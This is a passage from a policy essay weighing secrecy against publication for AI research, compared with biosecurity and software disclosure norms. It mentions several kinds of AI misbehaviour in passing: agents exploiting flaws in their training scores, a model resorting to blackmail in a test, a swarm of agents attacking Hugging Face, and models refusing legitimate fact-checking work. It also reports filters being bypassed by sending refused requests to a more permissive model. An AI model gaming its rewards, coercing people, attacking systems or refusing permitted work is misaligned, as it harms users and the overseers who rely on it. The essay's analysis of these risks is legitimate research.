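Christiano guessed that *r*, the fraction of a lost day regained later, was about 0.5, and that *m*, the value of a later day relative to a present one, was about 2. The net effect is then zero. He found values of *r* from 0 to 0.9 plausible, which give results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days when *m* is 2. He thought later days would be worth more because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments would be paying attention. He added that in many cases a later day might be worth much more than two present ones. If *m* is 4 and *r* is 0.5, the net gain is one day.

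So the argument depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. It also covers only the harm from acceleration, so someone who thinks *r* is zero can still favour publication if the gain in understanding is large enough.

### How Christiano's premises have held up

The premise about governments has held up in part, since AI capabilities have drawn lawmakers' attention more reliably than they have led to legislation. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm among US lawmakers in September 2026 after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. That month, two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). The bill has not become law, and *'This Is an Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) described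 criticism of lawmakers for ignoring such warnings.

It is also hard to attribute this attention to published test results. Christiano made an exception for "major warning shots", events so alarming that governments would react without any tests, and at least one possible example has occurred since. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told senators about the "Swarm", a group of about a thousand AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also told them that AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies. Some people do design tests with policymakers in mind, though. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point of an experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers.

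Christiano's view that agents are an unusually safe form of AI has held up less well. He expected an agent to work in steps that people could understand and approve, and thought that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious tendency to exploit flaws in how their trainers score them. Since then, developers have trained agents on the outcomes of whole tasks, which rewards whatever raises the score, and agents have exploited such flaws. The attack on Hugging Face is a further reason for doubt. Agents might still be safer than one huge model with no readable steps, but the claim that they are unusually safe now needs more support than he gave it.

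The overhang argument is also weaker. Christiano observed in a footnote that *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI one day closer. It is above average in neglected areas and below average in crowded ones. Agents were arguably neglected in 2023, but they are now central to the industry. By Christiano's reasoning, *r* for agents has therefore probably fallen to around zero or below, so a day lost by improving them is not recovered later. His case for publishing capability findings still holds, because his 5-to-10 guess didn't rely on the special advantages of agents. His tolerance for revealing details of agent design along with the findings is harder to defend.

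People can also speak publicly about AI's dangers while keeping methods secret. Leahy, who was responsible for Conjecture's secrets, stepped down as head of the company in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI. ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, compares the risk of extinction from such AI to the risk of nuclear war. A campaign like this has to tell the public what AI can do, but it doesn't need to explain how to build it.

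### Millidge's criticism of secrecy

Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, at first accepted the case for secrecy and turned against it after seeing it in practice. He granted that true infohazards exist, but his main complaint was that a person who keeps an idea secret never finds out whether it is any good. Most clever ideas in machine learning fail when somebody tries them, and their inventors can rarely tell in advance.

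In Millidge's experience, secrecy also made people overrate the novelty of their ideas. Someone who has decided not to pursue a dangerous idea has little reason to spend days searching the literature for it. More than once, he heard that an idea was extremely hazardous and later found that it had been public for years, with mixed results. An apparent gap in the literature may mean only that several doctoral students tried the idea, failed, and published nothing, because journals rarely publish negative results.

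Publishing does not guarantee careful checking either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the result suggests that Millidge's remedy would produce less feedback than he hoped unless researchers also had reasons to check one another's work.

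His other complaints concerned status and power, and resemble those of some biosecurity experts. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can test the claim. Access to secrets becomes a mark of rank. Leaders can defend decisions with reasons they refuse to give, and dishonest leaders can use the rules against whistleblowers. Conjecture had tried to prevent some of this by stating in its policy that access to a secret was not a sign of status and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. But the same policy gave the chief executive access to every secret and, in most cases, the power to decide whether a leak was deliberate. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for judging infohazard claims, which would at least require people to defend them to someone else. So far Navaie has tested only the accompanying scoring rubric,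 on eight papers.

Millidge would accept secrecy when there is strong empirical evidence that an idea meets four conditions:

- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community does not already know it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

A researcher who studies alignment through neuroscience objected to the second condition. If AGI needs a new kind of system, early versions will perform worse than existing systems, just as the first rockets would have seemed worse than good aeroplanes. The most hazardous work might then be a theory of the brain that hasn't yet produced impressive results. The researcher also thought people would probably ignore a stranger who named the next great idea, but might not ignore a famous scientist who named it in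 a keynote speech.

The objection is right about revolutionary ideas, but if no evidence is required, almost any speculation could count as revolutionary. Requiring evidence is also difficult in practice, because to show that a method works at scale, someone has to do the capabilities research that cautious people avoid before knowing whether to keep the result secret. Kosoy's suggestion of confidential experiments would help if the people running them had enough computing power and told some competent outsider what they found.

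Millidge's conditions are a test for method information only. Instructions for using an existing model to commit a crime could be dangerous to publish, but they would fail the first condition because they do not make AI more capable. A capability finding might fail it too, and the test would then not account for any harm caused by criminals using the finding to choose a model.

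## Where the comparison between biology and AI holds and where it fails

The biosecurity norm should fit AI best where people worry that someone will use knowledge to do deliberate harm, since biosecurity shares that worry. But the norm also rests on assumptions about how fast defenders can respond and how long secrets last, which may hold for biology but not for AI.

### Can defenders fix what people disclose?

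In computer security, researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately, perhaps 90 days before publishing a detailed account that teaches others to find similar ones. Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, argues that this openness has done a great deal of good but would be dangerous in biology. A software company can repair its product, programmers can avoid repeating the mistake, and users have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. Biology has no equivalent of the software company, a fix for one threat can take years, and a general fix may be impossible.

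Kaufman, who came to biosecurity from software engineering, asks readers to imagine a world that never developed computer security, where driverless cars and surgical robots run on old, unprotected code whose developers have moved on. Introducing modern norms for disclosing vulnerabilities there would go badly. On this reasoning, how cautious people should be depends on how good the defences are, so biologists could be more open if vaccines and air filters could stop most outbreaks.

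*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It helps attackers more if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. Those it helps most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people would start work on a solution, whether one exists and what it would cost to put in place. The last two factors favor defenders in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. But when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, owners would have had to replace the systems building by building to fix it.

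Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, an early text generator whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, such as the claim that defenders need access to a tool to guard against it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments carry over to AI, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits instead of code. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, so their conclusion is only one part of a decision about whether to publish.

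The possible responses also depend on where an AI model runs:

| | Who can fix a disclosed weakness | How the fix spreads | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No vendor; scientists and governments develop a defence | Slowly, through production and distribution | A fix may take years or not exist |
| Software | The maker, or the volunteers who maintain it | Through updates, often automatic | Too many reports for too few people |
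| AI served by its developer | The developer | At once, to everyone using its servers | Filters also stop legitimate work |
| Open-weight AI | Anyone, but only in their own copy | Only to people who choose the new version | Nobody can recall the old copies |

The table covers weaknesses in the AI system itself. A developer can stop its model from imitating voices, but it can't change a bank's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Filters also hinder defenders. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

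A case from 2026 tests how well disclosure works when a fix is possible. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company told HAWK's designers in June, shared advance copies with government and industry, and published on 28 July. The code it released attacks only a small version of HAWK that the designers had provided as a target. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July because, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, the straightforward repairs would have made it uncompetitive.

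Coordinated disclosure succeeded here, but the case was easy because nobody was using HAWK, so abandoning it exposed no one. Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model breaks a system that people rely on.

Its search for flaws in software already in use has gone less smoothly. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, companies and open-source projects use Mythos to look for weaknesses in important software, and Anthropic reports some findings to open-source maintainers itself. Anthropic's public dashboard lists 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore have a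 recorded fix. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, accepts part of the criticism but notes that the count leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also has a backlog, and says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it has too few people to validate what its models find.

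AI may not clear the backlog of software flaws soon. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well two leading models repaired six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

When people find flaws much faster than maintainers can repair them, software is closer to biology than Kaufman's contrast suggests. A publication deadline gives a neglectful company a reason to repair a flaw, but it doesn't give an overworked volunteer more time to do so. Still, VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, so disclosure has done little visible harm. Settling the question would require tracking what share of confirmed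 flaws maintainers repair before the details become public, and how many of the rest attackers then exploit.

### How long does withholding last?

Anyone who withholds a dangerous AI capability is competing with developers who give similar capabilities away. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that in early December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, had estimated a gap of six to seven months in October.

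These periods are very short by the standards of biosecurity. In Bakerlee and Alexanian's thirty-year example, publishing a weapon design ten years early lengthened the exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. If the design would otherwise stay secret for only three more months, publishing it would lengthen the exposure from 29.75 years to 30, or less than 1%. With seven months, the increase is about 2%.

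A short delay can still help if defenders finish a repair before it ends, and three months is about as long as the 90 days in Kaufman's example. But Anthropic's ledger gained only 15 fixes in roughly two months. At that rate, maintainers would complete about 50 fixes in the six or seven months before open-weight models catch up, and 4,866 reports are waiting. The ledger misses some fixes, and some of the reports are mistaken, but maintainers would have to work about a hundred times faster to clear the whole backlog in time.

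The estimates describe what models can do in general, and a particular secret may last a longer or shorter time. Earlier published work had pointed towards the HAWK attack, and in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) a researcher says that only one modest step was missing. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without taking that step, and Mythos needed about 60 hours. If Anthropic had kept the result to itself, someone else with a similar model could have found it. A secret about a pathogen may last longer, because anyone who guesses it still has to confirm it in a laboratory.

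Capabilities also leak through products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. According to Anthropic, the largest campaign, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. So even if a company keeps its methods secret, others can copy much of what those methods achieved once it sells access to the model. Anthropic saw no such attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Limiting access to a model may therefore protect a capability better than keeping its methods secret, though it would exclude many people with good reasons to use it.

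The existing lag arose while the leading companies were already keeping many of their methods secret. It might be shorter if they published everything, so the lag does not show that secrecy about methods is useless.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify a publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but should ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This keeps laboratories from all publishing because each expects the others to. The approach is less useful to a company whose competitors have already chosen to release their models' weights, because the company cannot decide for the whole field. To find out what withholding achieves in that case, researchers could measure how long openly released models take to match each dangerous ability a company withholds, and compare that delay with the time defenders need to prepare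 for the ability.

### Does talk tip off attackers?

American warnings may have drawn al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons, but nobody needs a warning to notice AI, because anyone can try a public chatbot and learn a good deal about what it can do. Discussion can still create some attention hazards by revealing which harmful tasks a model performs well, which requests its filters let through, and which company's model is the most permissive.

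In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could contribute to weapons. It did not claim that any of them intended harm. The company said it was withholding the names of institutions, the countries, and the "specific biological agents or research techniques involved", mainly to protect the researchers, who might be innocent and might come to harm if identified.

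Anthropic did not consistently withhold the names of the agents. It named chikungunya virus, avian influenza and the orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and described the general aims of the work, but in a case about toxins it did not name the toxin. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz repeated that the company had not disclosed the agents, then named the virus in one case. Anthropic may have meant that it withheld particular strains, but it published no criteria that would let a reader tell.

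A malicious reader might learn more from Anthropic's acknowledgment that its filters let most of the work through in three of the five cases, partly because it designed them to stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential. Governments and other developers need to know this to judge whether filters are enough, and Anthropic concluded that companies should offer the most advanced biological help only to vetted users. It also disclosed that when Claude would refuse a request, one platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic told the affected companies but did not name them publicly. That was a sensible use of targeted disclosure, since naming them would have helped attackers and the companies could act without publicity.

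Other parts of the same publication follow computer security practice. Anthropic named malicious programs, listed internet addresses that criminals had used, and named the countries involved in the conventional weapons cases. A network administrator can block an address the day it appears, but few readers could make comparable use of a laboratory's name.

Some biosecurity specialists welcomed Anthropic's openness. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for bringing real cases into a debate that often relied on hypothetical ones. Anthropic says it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be using its own platform to develop biological weapons.

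AI developers could also test whether publicity attracts attackers, which biosecurity researchers have had to infer from a few historical anecdotes. Anthropic has already searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It could also compare the number of suspicious requests before and after each publication. An increase would be evidence of an attention hazard, meaning that the publication itself drew attackers' interest. The comparison would miss anyone who read about Claude's filters and used a competitor's model instead.

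### Who checks claims that rest on withheld evidence?

Anthropic estimates that Claude gave the researcher working on avian influenza mainly clerical help with analysis and planning. That is reassuring if true, but outsiders can't read the conversations. Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the publication before its release, according to Volz. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, as saying that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks.

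Researchers can test some claims about biological danger and publish the results, as Hong and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks, though the trial does not rule out a small effect. This result agrees with Anthropic's view that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. However, Anthropic no longer offers that assurance for its current models, and the scientists in its five cases were not novices. Repeating the trial with current models and experienced biologists would be more informative.

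The terms on which reviewers can publish matter a great deal when the evidence has to stay private. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors the following month. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

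Thorstad met with refusals when he proposed an independent review of secret biological threats, so these arrangements improve on what he found. But the companies still decide what to redact. An assessor could reduce this problem by stating whether the company removed anything and whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

Cryptography offers other ways to check what somebody is withholding. Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the written details, for flaws it has not yet described publicly. Once the company releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has altered them. The hash can't show that the finding was correct. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company revised three totals down in November because many reported flaws turned out to be duplicates.

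Maintainers who receive the details can judge them properly. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. Security firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but the new service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

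Biosecurity has a similar tool in SecureDNA, which Kaufman recommended in the comments on his post. It checks orders of synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences without sending that list to the manufacturer. This would help screeners whom governments leave uninformed, but they would still have to trust whoever compiled the list.

Navaie's procedure for judging infohazard claims could apply to either field, although he wrote it for AI safety research. Authors could publish everything, publish with redactions, share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or delay its release. To restrict anything, they would need a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the project and an external expert. Its members would set out in writing:

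- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or limited access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure they had chosen
- when, or under what condition, they would reconsider

A public log would then record the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the members' signatures. Anyone could contest the decision, and at least half the committee members hearing the challenge would have to be new.

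Named reviewers would have something to lose by approving a weak excuse, and a fixed date would stop a restriction from continuing just because nobody reconsidered it, as might have happened with the botulinum toxin. But the lead researcher helps to judge their own case, and a log entry that describes the withheld material too closely can itself be an attention hazard.

AI companies and biologists would also need to set the review date differently. An AI company could base it on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the leading closed ones, because a restriction on describing an ability protects little once anyone can download a model that has it. A biologist has no comparable schedule and might do better to tie the review to an event, such as the approval of a treatment.
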